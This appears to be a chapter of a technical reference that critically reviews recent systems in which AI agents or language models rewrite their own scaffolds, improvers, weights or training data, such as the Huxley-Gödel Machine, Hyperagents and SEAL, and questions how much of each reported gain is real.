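Agent A makes up to three attempts at every task. This raises its score but doesn't help it decide what to change in an agent, and neither of its children beats it. Agent B keeps notes on which earlier edits helped. The notes are useless for ordinary tasks, so B scores no higher than the starting agent. But B consults them when it writes its children, and both children beat every agent in A's branch.

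When only A and B existed, a loop that always edits the best agent would have chosen A and might never have created B1 or B2. The DGM's rule could also have chosen B, but it would have been almost twice as likely to choose A.

### Scoring an agent by its descendants

Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026), in *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, score an agent by its *clade*, the biologist Julian Huxley's term for an ancestor together with all its descendants. Their measure, clade-metaproductivity, is the expected quality of the best agent in the clade when the search ends:

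$$\mathrm{CMP}(a) = E\left[\max_{a' \in C(a)} U(a')\right]$$

Here $C(a)$ is the final clade of agent $a$, $U(a')$ is the share of tasks that agent $a'$ solves, and $E$ is the average over possible runs of the search.

Wang and colleagues, who include Schmidhuber, prove that a loop with access to the true CMP of every agent could make the same choices as a Gödel machine. They assume that only the final agent matters, that tests are repeatable, that proofs use no resources and that every edit uses the same amount. The proof is short because the true CMP is already the value of each option, so the loop only has to pick the highest. A real loop has to estimate CMP from test results, and the theorem doesn't cover how accurate that estimate is.

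The estimate is the clade's overall pass rate. In the invented family, A's clade passed 27 of 60 tests (45%) and B's passed 31 of 60 (52%), so B's estimate is higher even though A itself scored higher. An average is an odd way to estimate a maximum, and Wang and colleagues partly correct for this by testing promising agents more often, which gives them more weight.

### How well an agent's own score predicts its descendants

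After each search, Wang and colleagues compared a prediction for each agent with the score of its best descendant. For SICA and the DGM, the prediction was the agent's own score. For the Huxley-Gödel Machine (HGM), it was the pass rate of the agent's descendants, excluding the branch that contained the best one so that the prediction didn't include part of the answer. In the correlations below, 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation. The weighted figures give more weight to predictions based on more tests.

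| Prediction | SWE-bench, weighted | SWE-bench, unweighted | Polyglot, weighted | Polyglot, unweighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own score (SICA) | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| Own score (DGM) | 0.29 | 0.41 | 0.38 | 0.36 |
| Clade's pass rate (HGM) | 0.78 | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.87 |

So an agent's own score is a weak guide to how good its best descendant will be, accounting for between 8% and 20% of the variation by the weighted figures. The clade's record is a better guide, though only slightly better on SWE-bench without the weighting.

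These low correlations don't show that high-scoring agents produce poor descendants. An agent's descendants are also its ancestors' descendants, which distorts the comparison. In a line of four versions that score 40%, 45%, 50% and 55%, the best descendant of each of the first three is the same 55% agent, so their own scores don't predict their best descendant's score, even though every parent produced a better child. The starting agent is an extreme case, since it usually has one of the lowest scores and every other agent descends from it. Noise in the scores weakens the correlation further. A cleaner test would give every agent the same number of children and compare the children's scores.

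CMP also reflects how well an agent scored to begin with, not only its skill at making improvements. If an agent scores 50% and its children score 48%, its clade rates higher than that of a 20% agent whose children score 40%, although only the 20% agent produced any improvement. That is reasonable for choosing which agent to build on, but a test of whether a system has become better at improving itself has to remove the effect of the starting score.

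### Choosing parents by lineage

HGM doesn't simply edit the agent whose clade has the highest pass rate, because a clade with few tests may be better than it looks. It uses Thompson sampling, a method from 1933 for choosing among options with uncertain payoffs. For each agent it draws a random number

$$\theta(a) \sim \mathrm{Beta}\big(\tau(1+S(a)),\; \tau(1+F(a))\big)$$

and then edits the agent with the highest draw. $S(a)$ and $F(a)$ are the numbers of tests that the agent's clade has passed and failed. The draws fall close to the pass rate if the clade has many tests and spread widely if it has few, so a little-tested clade sometimes wins. The factor $\tau$ is the total budget divided by what is left of it. It starts at 1 and grows, which makes the choice less random towards the end.

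If only A and B were competing, B would win about 77% of the draws at the start and about 93%, with the same test results, after three quarters of the budget had been used (this reference's calculation).

A similar draw, based only on each agent's own test results, decides which agent to test next. HGM runs one task at a time, so it can abandon a poor agent after a few failures, whereas the DGM gives every working child at least ten tasks. A third rule limits the number of agents to roughly $n^{0.6}$ after $n$ tests, or about 16 after 100 tests and 55 after 800.

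### Results and costs

Wang and colleagues gave all three systems the same starting agent, the same models and up to 800 tests. On SWE-bench, GPT-5 wrote the edits and GPT-5 mini solved the tasks. On Polyglot, a large version of Qwen3-Coder wrote the edits and a small version solved the tasks.

| Search | SWE-bench (60 tasks) | CPU-hours | Polyglot (subset) | CPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 40.0% | – | 20.3% | – |
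| SICA | 50.0% | did not finish | 25.4% | 572 |
| DGM | 53.3% | 1,231 | 27.1% | 2,385 |
| HGM | 56.7% | 517 | 30.5% | 347 |

HGM's lead over the DGM is only about two tasks on each benchmark. Wang and colleagues report one score per system and don't show how scores vary across repeated runs, so luck could easily explain a lead of this size. In Darzi and colleagues' twelve-run comparison, choosing parents by lineage scored 1 to 4 points higher than choosing edits by the parent's own score, though the two methods also allocated their tests differently.

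The saving in time is much larger, but some of it comes from scheduling rather than from choosing better parents. HGM starts a new edit or test as soon as a processor is free, and much of this scheduling could probably be added to the DGM. All the experiments together, including those with SICA and the DGM, cost about $5,000.

In a longer run of 8,000 tests on all 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks, the score rose from 53.2% to 61.4%. Wang and colleagues then tried the final agent on SWE-bench Lite, a related benchmark. On the 207 tasks that the search had not used, it solved 40.1%, compared with 34.8% for its starting agent and 39.6% for SWE-agent, a leading hand-built scaffold, with the same model. The paper describes HGM as reaching human-level agent design. On these tasks it solved one more than the human design (83 against 82), so, like SICA and the DGM, it matched good human engineering.

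HGM is a better way of choosing parents, and it would work even if no agent became better at editing. At least one agent did change how it edits, and now carries out several rounds of self-modification for each instruction. Wang and colleagues found this by reading the code, which isn't enough to determine whether the change improved the agent's children.

### An improver that can edit itself

In the DGM, o1 uses a fixed prompt to choose what each agent should change. In March 2026, Jenny Zhang, the DGM's lead author, and researchers at Meta, the University of British Columbia and other institutions released *Hyperagents*, which describes a system that can edit this step too. A hyperagent is a single program that combines a task agent, which solves problems, with an improver, which rewrites the program, including its own code. The archive works much as it does in the DGM. The evaluator and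 the language models stay fixed, as does the rule for choosing parents in the main experiments.

The change matters most outside coding, where an agent can get better at its task without getting any better at improving itself. The researchers point out that an agent that learned to write better poetry would not necessarily become better at rewriting its own code.

Both parts start out simple. The task agent calls a language model once and returns the answer. The improver has a command line, a file editor and an instruction to modify any part of the codebase. It also receives the location of earlier test results and the number of rounds left.

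The Decoder's *Meta's hyperagents improve at tasks and improve at improving* reports that the hyperagents' scores rose from 0.084 to 0.267 on Polyglot, from 0.0 to 0.710 on paper review and from 0.060 to 0.372 on robot reward design. Each final score is the median of five runs. With the same models and 80 rounds, the DGM gained 16.5 percentage points on Polyglot, close to the hyperagents' 18, so the editable improver made little difference in coding.

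In paper review, the agent reads a research paper and predicts whether a conference accepted it. The researchers acknowledge that the starting score was 0.0 because the model's answers weren't in the format the evaluator required, so all of them counted as wrong. An agent that accepted 99% of papers got 49% of its predictions right, so a realistic starting point is about 0.5. A hand-written reviewing agent scored 0.630, which is within the hyperagents' 95% confidence interval of 0.590 to 0.750.

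In robot reward design, the agent writes the reward function, which is code that scores a simulated four-legged robot's movements as the robot learns. The search used a walking task, and the final test asked for a reward that gets the robot's body as high as possible. Rewarding height directly makes the robot stand up straight, which scores 0.348. The hyperagents usually wrote rewards that made it jump. Some of the gain here also came from fixing basic faults, since most of the starting agent's reward functions crashed or taught the robot nothing useful.

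### The controls with a fixed improver

To test whether the editable improver caused these gains, the researchers repeated the search with the original improver making every edit. They also ran the DGM with its fixed instructions rewritten by hand for the new fields. Each search lasted 100 rounds.

| Version | Paper review | Robot reward design |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 0.0 | 0.060 |
| Original improver makes every edit | 0.0 | 0.213 |
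| DGM, original instructions | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| DGM, instructions rewritten by hand | 0.590 | 0.348 |
| Hyperagents | 0.710 | 0.372 |

The hyperagents did significantly better than the version with the original improver in both fields. In the corresponding DGM control, a fixed editor achieved more than half of the gain, so self-modification appears to matter much more for the hyperagents.

But the control is also very weak. A median of 0.0 means that in at least three of the five runs, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, which wrote the edits, spent 100 rounds without producing an agent that answered in the right format. The bare instruction to modify the code probably didn't lead it to look for the fault in the test results, since fixing the format can hardly have been beyond its programming ability. Rewriting the DGM's instructions by hand removed most of the problem, and the hyperagents' lead over that version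 was not statistically significant.

The hyperagents therefore seem to have discovered roughly what a competent person would have put in the prompt. This saves human work and does make the system better at improving itself, but a system can make this kind of gain only once.

### Moving an evolved improver to a new field

The most direct evidence comes from comparing how an old and a new improver work on the same program. STOP's meta-utility scored improvers by the programs they produced. The hyperagent experiments went further and applied improvers that had evolved on paper review and robot reward tasks to grading solutions to mathematical olympiad problems.

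They first had to pick an improver from each of five earlier runs. Their selection rule was

$$G(i) = \frac{1}{|D(i)|}\sum_{j \in D(i)} (\alpha_j - \alpha_i)\,0.6^{\,d(i,j)}$$

where $D(i)$ is the set of agent $i$'s descendants, $\alpha$ is an agent's score and $d(i,j)$ is the number of generations between $i$ and $j$. Unlike CMP, this subtracts the agent's own score and counts only the improvement after it. Distant descendants count for less, because their gains owe less to the original agent. In the invented family, A gets −4.5 points and B gets +10.5.

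Each improver then had 50 rounds to produce a better grader, and the researchers reset it to its original form every round so that it couldn't improve along the way. The score, called imp@50, is the gain from the starting grader to the best new one on held-out problems:

$$\mathrm{imp@}50 = \max_{A'} \text{score}(A') - \text{score}(A)$$

The researchers choose the best grader on separate validation problems. They also moved each half of the hyperagent on its own, to find out which half was responsible for the gain:

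| What they moved | imp@50 in each of the five runs | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (original improver) | 0.00, 0.01, 0.00, 0.00, 0.13 | 0.00 |
| Task agent only | 0.56, 0.10, 0.00, 0.00, 0.19 | 0.10 |
| Improver only | 0.66, 0.63, 0.57, 0.55, 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Both | 0.63, 0.63, 0.60, 0.54, 0.63 | 0.63 |

All five runs with an evolved improver did far better than all five runs in which nothing was transferred. If the improvers were equally good, such a complete separation would occur less than 1% of the time. When the original improver started from an evolved task agent, one run reached 0.56, but the other four reached at most 0.19. Transferring the improver alone worked as well as transferring the whole hyperagent, so the advantage doesn't depend on inherited skill at the old tasks. Improvers that had evolved in the DGM with hand-written instructions brought no gains in the new field.

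The researchers attribute the success to general techniques the improvers had acquired. Some recorded every generation's scores and calculated whether they were rising. Others kept notes, for example that generation 55 was accurate but rejected too many papers, while generation 64 was better balanced. These explanations are plausible, but they come only from reading the code. Removing the notes or the score records from an evolved improver would show how much each contributes.

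### Better at repairs, or better at improvement?

The researchers have a strong case that the evolved improvers are better than the original one. The size of the improvement is harder to judge, because the starting grader also scored 0.0 due to a formatting failure. There are four possible grades, so random guesses in the right format would score about 0.25. A hand-written prompt called ProofAutoGrader scored 0.670 on the same problems, slightly more than the evolved improvers reached in 50 rounds.

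The test therefore shows that evolved improvers can reliably repair a broken program and make it nearly as good as a decent human design, but not that they are better at improving a program that already works, which any later round of self-improvement requires. The only evidence on that is a less impressive result from a 200-round run that started from ProofAutoGrader and used an evolved improver. The score rose from 0.670 to 0.700, and from 0.561 to 0.601 on the full benchmark. There is no matching run with the original improver, so even this gain may not depend on the evolved one.

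The researchers also compared the methods by number of rounds, not by computation. Evolved improvers can call the language model more often in each round, up to a time limit, and the researchers did not equalize token use or cost across methods. Some of the gain may therefore come from using more computation per round.

*The Meta-Agent Challenge* (2026) sets a harder test, in which existing coding agents build new agents for a given model and the results are compared with human-built ones. Fixing a format isn't enough to do well. Only 5 of 39 configurations beat the average of the human baseline, and four of the five used Claude models. None fully surpassed the baseline on SWE-bench or on graduate-level science questions. These coding agents had not evolved their own improvers, but researchers could use the same set-up to compare an improver before and after it evolves.

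### Does the rate of gain rise?

The hyperagent results suggest that improvement skill did not keep growing. If it had, each stretch of the search should have added more than the one before, at least until the tasks ran out. Evolved improvers that stayed frozen raised the maths-grading score to 0.630 in 50 rounds, while those that could go on editing themselves reached only 0.640 in 200 rounds. Hyperagents that started from scratch reached 0.610 in 200 rounds, which is not significantly different from 0.640. Starting with evolved improvers saved time but made little difference to the final score.

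The researchers report that improvement levels off within a few hundred rounds. They suggest that the fixed set of tasks may be responsible, and note that raising a score from 0.7 to 0.8 is usually harder than raising it from 0.0 to 0.1. Both explanations are reasonable, so the plateau doesn't prove that the system has stopped getting better at improving itself.

Letting the system edit more of itself didn't clearly help either. In one experiment, the hyperagents could also rewrite the rule for choosing parents, which started as random choice. In every run, they soon reinvented a textbook rule that balances high scores against little-explored options. Their average score over the two fields was 0.491, compared with 0.428 for random choice and 0.532 for the hand-written rule, but none of these differences was significant.

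The researchers state that their results don't establish self-accelerating improvement. The transfer test measures improvement skill at only two points, before evolution and after up to 100 rounds. Two points can show a gain, but it takes at least three to tell whether the gains are growing or shrinking. A suitable test would take improvers from rounds 0, 25, 50, 75 and 100 of one search, give each the same working program and the same number of tokens, and compare their results. At the paper's average rates, five repeats for each improver would use roughly 550 million tokens, about as much as seven of the 100-round searches on paper review and robot rewards (this reference's own arithmetic).

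## Can a model change its own weights or training?

Hyperagents, like the other scaffold-editing systems, do not change the frozen model's knowledge or tendencies, which may be one reason such searches level off. A change to the weights alters the model itself and remains in effect in any scaffold.

Sheng's 2022 loop started each network from random weights, whereas more recent systems keep what the model has already learned. In some of these systems, a language model writes new values directly into the weights, while in others it writes the data or settings for a training run.

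### A session on its own weights

In November 2026, Fan, He and colleagues (*Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*) gave the open model Qwen3.5-27B a copy of its own 27 billion weights and asked it to get better at competition mathematics. They blocked gradients, the calculations a training program uses to determine which way to move each weight. Every new value had to come from code the model wrote.

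Each session started with a diagnosis, in which the model answered 256 practice problems and received the graded answers. At each turn after that, it either ran Python code that read or changed the weights, or requested a "forward pass". This term usually means a single run of the network, which produces one token, but here it means a whole batch, which in the later sessions could be up to 128 complete answers. A pass could also return the network's *hidden states*, the lists of numbers that each layer sends to the next. Each session allowed 200 code runs and 20 passes, so the passes in a later session could produce up to 2,560 answers.

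The diagnosis found one fault, which was that the model often failed to finish its answers. In the first session, 35% of the answers reached the limit of 16,384 tokens before the model had finished reasoning, and these received no credit. Nearly all the finished answers were correct. People had already supplied much of the method by instructing the model to look first at its wrong and unfinished answers, find the parts of the network behind the failure, and submit an edit only if it clearly reduced the failure without lowering accuracy.

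### A weight edit in two dimensions

Fan and colleagues also supplied a small function that computes

$$W' = W - \alpha\,uu^{\top}W$$

Here $W$ is a weight matrix through which a layer adds its output to the hidden state, $u$ is a unit vector, and $\alpha$ is the fraction of the component along $u$ to remove.

Real hidden states have thousands of entries, but two are enough to show the effect. Suppose the average hidden state is $(1, 2)$ in finished answers and $(4, 6)$ in unfinished ones. The difference is $(3, 4)$, which has length 5, so $u = (0.6, 0.8)$. Take a matrix that turns the input $(1, 1)$ into the output $(4, 3)$. The part of this output that lies along $u$ is $0.6 \times 4 + 0.8 \times 3 = 4.8$. With $\alpha = 0.5$, the edit is

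$$\begin{pmatrix}4 & 0\\ 0 & 3\end{pmatrix} - 0.5\begin{pmatrix}1.44 & 1.44\\ 1.92 & 1.92\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}3.28 & -0.72\\ -0.96 & 2.04\end{pmatrix}$$

The same input now gives $(2.56, 1.08)$. The edit has halved the output's feature along $u$, from 4.8 to 2.4, and left the part at right angles to $u$ unchanged at 1.4.

If that feature makes the model keep reasoning, the edited model should stop sooner. But the two averages may differ for other reasons, for example because unfinished answers tend to come from harder problems, so the model has to test the edit.

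### The paired test

To test an edit, the unedited and the edited model answer the same problems with the same random seeds. For problem $i$, let $d_i$ be the share of answers that the edited model gets right minus the share that the unedited model gets right. The test reports the average difference $\bar d$ over all $m$ problems and its standard error:

$$\bar d = \frac{d_1 + \dots + d_m}{m}, \qquad \mathrm{SE} = \frac{s}{\sqrt{m}}$$

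Here $s$ is the sample standard deviation of the differences, a measure of their spread.

Suppose each model answers four problems twice, and the edited model gets one more answer right on each of two problems and does equally well on the other two. The differences in accuracy are 0.5, 0, 0.5 and 0. The average gain is 25 percentage points with a standard error of about 14, so even a large improvement on a test this small could be luck.

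Pairing stops an easy set of problems from favouring either model, but some chance remains because generation is not exactly reproducible. When the same model answers twice with the same seed, the two answers begin alike and then diverge. Fan and colleagues therefore warn that a single pair of answers doesn't show what an edit caused.

### What the sessions produced

Under the first protocol, the model withdrew the edit from its first session. Tests at 16,384 tokens were slow, and the model had used only 7 of its 20 passes when time ran out. Fan and colleagues then ran a session with a limit of 4,096 tokens. The model first edited late layers, where finished and unfinished answers differed most, but its tests showed that these edits mostly hurt. Its final edit removed 5% of one direction at layer 8 of 64.

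On 39 practice problems, that edit raised accuracy from 22.4% to 29.6%. The main evaluation used 490 held-out problems, with eight answers to each and the full limit of 16,384 tokens, and the score rose from 57.2% to 58.3%. If the edit had no effect, a rise at least this large would occur by chance about 4% of the time, so the evidence for an improvement is weak, and the improvement is small.

The second protocol kept the 4,096-token limit during sessions but let the model test up to four edits side by side. It also added a check on 256 reserved practice problems, after which the model decided whether to submit its edit. Fan and colleagues report the first eight sessions in full. The changes below are in percentage points:

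| Session | Edit | Decision | Change in the check | Change on held-out problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Raise the time-step bias by 3.0 in 7 layers | Submitted | +2.5 | +0.5 |
| 2 | Subtract five times a measured direction in the last layer | Submitted | +6.6 | +4.0 |
| 3, 4 and 7 | None kept | Withdrew | – | – |
| 5 | Raise the log decay rate in one layer | Withdrew | +0.2 | – |
| 6 | Lower the log decay rate in nine layers | Withdrew | +0.2 | – |
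| 8 | Raise the time-step bias by 0.5 in 48 layers | Submitted | +2.5 | +6.6 |

In the best of eight sessions, the held-out score rose from 57.2% to 63.8%. The 95% confidence interval for the gain is 5.0 to 8.1 points, so luck is not a plausible explanation. But the average gain per session is 1.4 points if a withdrawal counts as no change (this reference's own arithmetic).

The winning edit adds 0.5 to a setting in all 48 of the model's linear-attention layers, without using the supplied function. According to the model's explanation, this makes the layers' memory of the text fade faster, so long reasoning gets stuck less often.

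Session 2 did use the formula, but with $\alpha = 5$, which reverses the direction and makes it four times as strong instead of weakening it. In the two-dimensional example, the 4.8 would become −19.2. Because the edit is in the last layer, just before the network computes the probabilities of the next token, it may do little more than make the marker that ends the reasoning more likely. Fan and colleagues don't test this.

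### More finished answers, not better ones

Both of the larger gains came with a drop in unfinished answers. Subtracting the solved and unfinished answers from the total gives the share that finished but were wrong (this reference's own arithmetic):

| Model | Solved | Unfinished | Finished but wrong | Correct among finished answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 57.2% | 33.6% | 9.2% | 86% |
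| Session 2 edit | 61.3% | 28.8% | 9.9% | 86% |
| Session 8 edit | 63.8% | 26.1% | 10.1% | 86% |

A finished answer was as likely to be correct after the edits as before. With the session 8 edit, 7.5% more of the answers finished and 6.6% more were correct, so the whole net gain could come from answers that no longer ran out of tokens. The first protocol's small gain fits this explanation. Its edit produced a net gain of 42 correct answers out of 3,920. Answers that ran out of tokens before the edit and finished correctly after it outnumbered those that did the reverse by 41, which accounts for all but one of the 42.

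The newly finished answers may belong to harder problems, in which case reasoning would have improved slightly even though the figure stayed at 86%. However, the results can be explained without assuming this.

Finishing more often is a real improvement for someone who pays for every token, but simpler methods might also achieve this. Only about one in six of the original model's unfinished answers had fallen into a loop, so many of the others might have finished with a larger token limit. Fan and colleagues could also have prompted the model to reason more briefly, or had the program running it cut the reasoning off and request an answer. They mention such controls on reasoning length but don't compare their edits with any of them.

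The search also has no control. A good one would be a script that raises or lowers each kind of bias by a few fixed amounts, tests every change on the practice problems and keeps the best. Adding random noise to the weights would be too weak a baseline, since a little noise tends to change almost nothing and a lot can break the network. The winning edit is the sort of change the script would try. If the script found it with the same number of test answers, the model's reasoning about its own hidden states would have added little.

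The edits may also weaken abilities that a mathematics test doesn't measure. A memory that fades faster could make the model worse at recalling a detail from the start of a long document. The held-out problems came from the same pool as the practice problems, and Fan and colleagues report no other test of the session 8 edit.

### Why the gains do not stack

Each of the eight consecutive sessions that Fan and colleagues report started from the original weights, although their statement that the model's "accuracy only rises" over the sessions suggests that each built on the last. The edit from session 8 contains nothing from session 2, and it replaced the earlier edit when it came into use.

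The gains of 0.5, 4.0 and 6.6 points can't be added up. Fan and colleagues report no test of the edits in combination, and their effects would probably overlap because they aim at the same unfinished answers. If every answer finished and 86% were correct, this kind of repair would bring the score to 86%. The true ceiling is probably lower, since the problems on which the model still runs out of tokens are likely to be the hardest.

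The curve's upward shape depends heavily on how it is plotted. Each point shows the accuracy of the last edit the model submitted. A withdrawal leaves that accuracy unchanged, so five of the eight points cannot go down. An edit that performs worse than the original model is also unlikely to pass the check on reserved problems.

Neither rule stops a submitted edit from being worse than the previous one, because the check compares each edit with the original weights and not with the model in use. The sessions differed only in their random seed, so their order was arbitrary, and three edits of different quality come in rising order by chance one time in six. If session 8 had come before session 2, the curve would have dropped from 63.8% to 61.3%. A loop that compared the check scores, +6.6 for session 2 and +2.5 for session 8, would have rejected session 8's edit even though it was the better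 one.

The edited model also did no editing itself, because the model that reasoned and wrote code kept its original weights throughout and its edits affected only the copy it tested. The experiment therefore shows a gain on the task but does not test recursive self-improvement. Fan and colleagues suggest having the edited model run the next session. That would show whether finishing more mathematics problems makes a model a better editor, which is far from obvious.

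### Smaller models and a damaged copy

Fan and colleagues gave smaller Qwen3.5 models the task of the first protocol. The model with 2 billion weights never made an edit. Nine in ten of its code runs failed, and it described itself as a text model with no weights it could edit. The model with 4 billion weights tested edits 17 times and solved nothing in any test, but it kept adding changes and withdrew them only at the end. The model with 9 billion weights mostly added random noise. It tested its changes on problems it already failed, where no edit could lower the score, and submitted a change that lowered its held-out accuracy from 47.5% to 0%.

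They conclude that the ability to rewrite one's own weights "emerges with scale". The larger and smaller models clearly behaved differently, as in STOP, where GPT-4 could write a better improver and GPT-3.5 could not. But the evidence is weaker than the phrase suggests, because each smaller model had only one complete session on its own weights. At the token limit that all four sizes shared, the largest model didn't improve itself either. Its successes came with faster tests, and its larger successes came under a protocol that was never used with the smaller models. The final check in that protocol would probably have warned the 9-billion-parameter model about its edit.

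In a separate experiment, Fan and colleagues overwrote eight rows of one matrix in a copy of the 27-billion-parameter model with very large random numbers. The copy then solved no held-out problems. The undamaged model, which had been told only that some values were corrupt, compared the largest weight in each matrix with the median. The ratio was 1,397 in the damaged matrix and at most 162 in the others. The model then capped extreme values in the damaged matrix and 19 healthy ones, which raised the copy's score to 33.0%, compared with 58.5% for an undamaged model. Capping the healthy matrices made the repair worse, since capping only the damaged one would have raised the score to 55.0%. The repair also raised accuracy on image tasks from 7.3% to 70.2%.

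This fault was easy to find once the model checked the sizes of the weights. Noise less than a third as strong left the copy about as accurate as the original, so the experiment could only test whether the model could repair an extreme fault.

### A strong model edits a weak one

Earlier the same month, Rikiya Takehi, Jayden Teoh, Alex Zhang and Omar Khattab published *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*, a blog post in which GPT-6 Astra edits other networks. Root.cz's *AI už dokáže upravovat neuronové sítě bez jejich přetrénování* dates it to 2 November 2026 and reports that the MIT team released complete logs, including the edited networks and the code Astra ran. That makes the results unusually easy to check.

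The main success was with Qwen3.5-0.8B, a model with about 800 million weights that tended to repeat itself until it ran out of tokens. Astra traced the loops to a direction in two of the model's layers and corrected it, changing 131,072 weights, or 0.016% of the total. A Russian account of the work, *«Как редактирование генов для нейронных сетей»* (2026), gives the scores before and after:

| Measure | Before | After |
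|---|---|---|
| Answers that reached the limit of 32,768 tokens on MATH-500 | 93% | 33.1% |
| MATH-500 (competition mathematics) | 7.9% | 48.1% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 13.8% | 67.1% |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 21% | 62.3% |

These gains are much larger than those of the 27-billion-parameter model, mainly because this model was much more broken before the edit. About 60% more of the MATH-500 answers now ended before the limit, which could account for the 40-point rise in accuracy without any new mathematical ability. The rise on IFEval is useful evidence that the edit fixed a general fault, not just performance on one mathematics test.

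The team also tried the method on Gemma 3 270M, a small model that hardly ever looped. Astra found no edit that significantly improved its mathematics. Ordinary mistakes in arithmetic and algebra did not come from one local fault that an edit could remove. This failure is more informative about the method's reach than the success is, since most of a weak model's shortcomings don't come from a single fault. It also makes the results from the 27-billion-parameter model easier to interpret, because those results concern the same family of models and the same kind of failure, answers that don't end.

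Astra is far more capable than the model it edited, so the experiment is closer to a model writing a sub-model than to self-modification. The successful session took about 20 hours, according to the Russian business outlet Инк. In other tests, Astra used only a small network's weights to identify which video game the network could play, and it wrote working networks for other games from scratch.

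### A model that writes its own training data

Direct weight edits suit faults that a model can locate. A model can't easily learn a new set of facts that way, because nobody knows which weights to change for each fact. In *Self-Adapting Language Models*, Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025) have the model write its own training material, and an ordinary training program calculates the weight changes. They call their system SEAL and each piece of training material a *self-edit*.

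In the main experiment, SEAL has to learn the contents of a short passage:

1. The model reads the passage and writes a list of statements that follow from it.
2. A training program updates a copy of the model on those statements.
3. The updated copy answers questions about the passage without having it in view.
4. The outer loop picks the self-edit that led to the best answers and trains the model to write more like it.

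The training in step 2 uses LoRA, which adjusts a small set of added weights and takes much less computing than changing all the model's weights. Step 4 changes the model that writes the self-edits, so the self-edits for later passages improve too.

Rewriting a passage helps because a model trained on one wording often learns to reproduce that wording without being able to use the facts in it. A list of consequences presents each fact in several ways. A model trained directly on the passage answered 33.5% of the questions correctly, compared with 47.0% for one trained on SEAL's self-edits. These self-edits also worked better than training material written by GPT-4.1, a much stronger model.

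A second experiment used puzzles from ARC, in which a solver infers a rule from a few coloured grids. In each self-edit, the model chose whether to add rotated or reflected copies of the examples, how fast the weights should change and how many passes to make over the data. Zweiger and colleagues trained a model with 1 billion weights on 11 puzzles and tested it on 8 others, with five self-edits for each. The share of self-edits that led to a correct answer rose from 20% (8 of 40) before the model had learned to write them to 72.5% (29 of 40) afterwards.

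That comparison comes close to a direct test of improvement skill, because the earlier and later models each write edits for the same puzzles and the researchers count how many work. By this measure, SEAL clearly became better at improving itself. But the researchers had kept only puzzles that the small model could solve with good settings, and settings chosen by a person still did better than SEAL's. In earlier research, one set of hand-picked settings had worked for every puzzle, so the model may have learned a single good default rather than how to adapt to each puzzle.

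The improvement in step 4 also depends on a fixed training procedure and on questions with known answers. SEAL gains facts when it learns from a passage, but there is no evidence that those facts help it write the next self-edit. The recursive improvement happens in the outer loop, which people designed.

Forgetting is a more serious obstacle. When SEAL learned one passage after another, its accuracy on the earlier passages gradually fell. The same weights hold many facts, so an update that stores a new fact can damage others. Scaffold edits rarely have this problem, since adding a tool to a program does not change the other tools. A model that improves itself over many rounds of weight changes would have to keep its old abilities while gaining new ones, and an evaluator that tests only the latest task would not detect the loss of earlier abilities.

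### Programs that combine or redesign networks

A model can also write the program that changes the weights. Yoichi Ishibashi and colleagues described an early example, Self-Developing, in 2024. Their language model wrote code for merging the weights of existing models, for instance by averaging them in different proportions. The researchers tested the merged models on mathematics and trained the code-writing model to produce programs more like those that had worked better. Merging takes little compute because it requires no new training, but it can only recombine what the existing models have learned.

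A more ambitious version appears in doubleAI's *Can LLMs redesign themselves as they train?* (2026), which the company published on its own blog in November. As a network trains, an AI agent looks for things the network fails to learn and changes the data, objective, update rule or architecture. Its main tool is the *code layer*, a small program that the agent writes and inserts into the network. Ordinary training then adjusts everything around the program, including how much the network relies on it.

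The clearest result concerns textbook algorithms. A network trained on inputs of certain sizes failed on the sizes in between, even after twice as much training, so a lack of training is unlikely to explain the failure. According to doubleAI, code layers raised its accuracy at those sizes from 33% to 79%. But a program can express a textbook algorithm exactly, so this is close to the best case for the method. A comparison with an ordinary program written by the same agent outside the network would show how much it helps to put the code inside.

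In that experiment, the agent redesigned a different network. The company also had DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash act as the agent on itself. The company reports that a code layer that reads the model's hidden states raised its accuracy on problems from two mathematics competitions, AIME 2026 and HMMT 2026, from 64% to 71%. If the test used about 30 problems from each competition, the gain is roughly four problems, and its reliability depends on how often the model attempted each one. As with the edits to Qwen3.5-27B, it also matters how many of the new correct answers were ones the model had previously failed to finish.

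## How much of the reported gain is real?

Most of these searches test dozens of versions on at most a few hundred tasks and report the best score. That score is partly luck, because even if eight identical copies were tested, some would probably score higher than others by chance. The starting version wasn't chosen for its score, so comparing the best version with it tends to overstate the gain.

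### The luck of the winner

Suppose an agent solves each task with probability $p$, independently of the others. Its score on $n$ tasks then has a standard error of

$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

At a success rate of 50%, the standard error of an agent's score is about 3.5 percentage points on 200 tasks and 6.5 on 60. If a search produces 80 agents, all with the same 50% true success rate as the starting agent, and their scores are independent, the highest score will be on average about 2.43 standard errors above the true rate. On 200 tasks, the highest score would therefore be 58.6% on average, an apparent gain of 8.6 points even though no agent had improved. On 60 tasks, the apparent gain would be 15.7 points.

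Real searches exaggerate gains less than this, partly because they test in stages. The Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM) first tests an agent on at most 60 SWE-bench tasks, and only the leaders are tested on another 140. If the leader's 15.7-point gain on the first 60 were pure luck, it would average 50% on the other 140, and its combined score would be about 54.7%. That would still be about 4.7 points too high, because the first 60 tasks count toward the combined score.

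All the agents also face the same tasks, so none gets an easier set. Suppose every agent always solves 40% of the tasks, never solves another 40%, and has an even chance on each of the remaining 20%. Luck then affects only that last group, so the standard error on 200 tasks falls to 1.6 points, and the expected lead of the best of 80 agents falls to 3.8 points.

This assumes that equally good agents find the same tasks easy, which may not be true. *ReCreate* (2026) compares five human-designed scaffolds that run the same model. The best one solved 147 issues, the five together solved 184, and only 52 were solved by all five. *ReCreate* counts the 37 issues that the best scaffold missed as failures a better scaffold could fix, though a second run of the same scaffold would probably have solved some of them. If scaffolds have different strengths, a search will favour agents that happen to suit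 its test tasks, and repeating the test on the same tasks won't reveal this.

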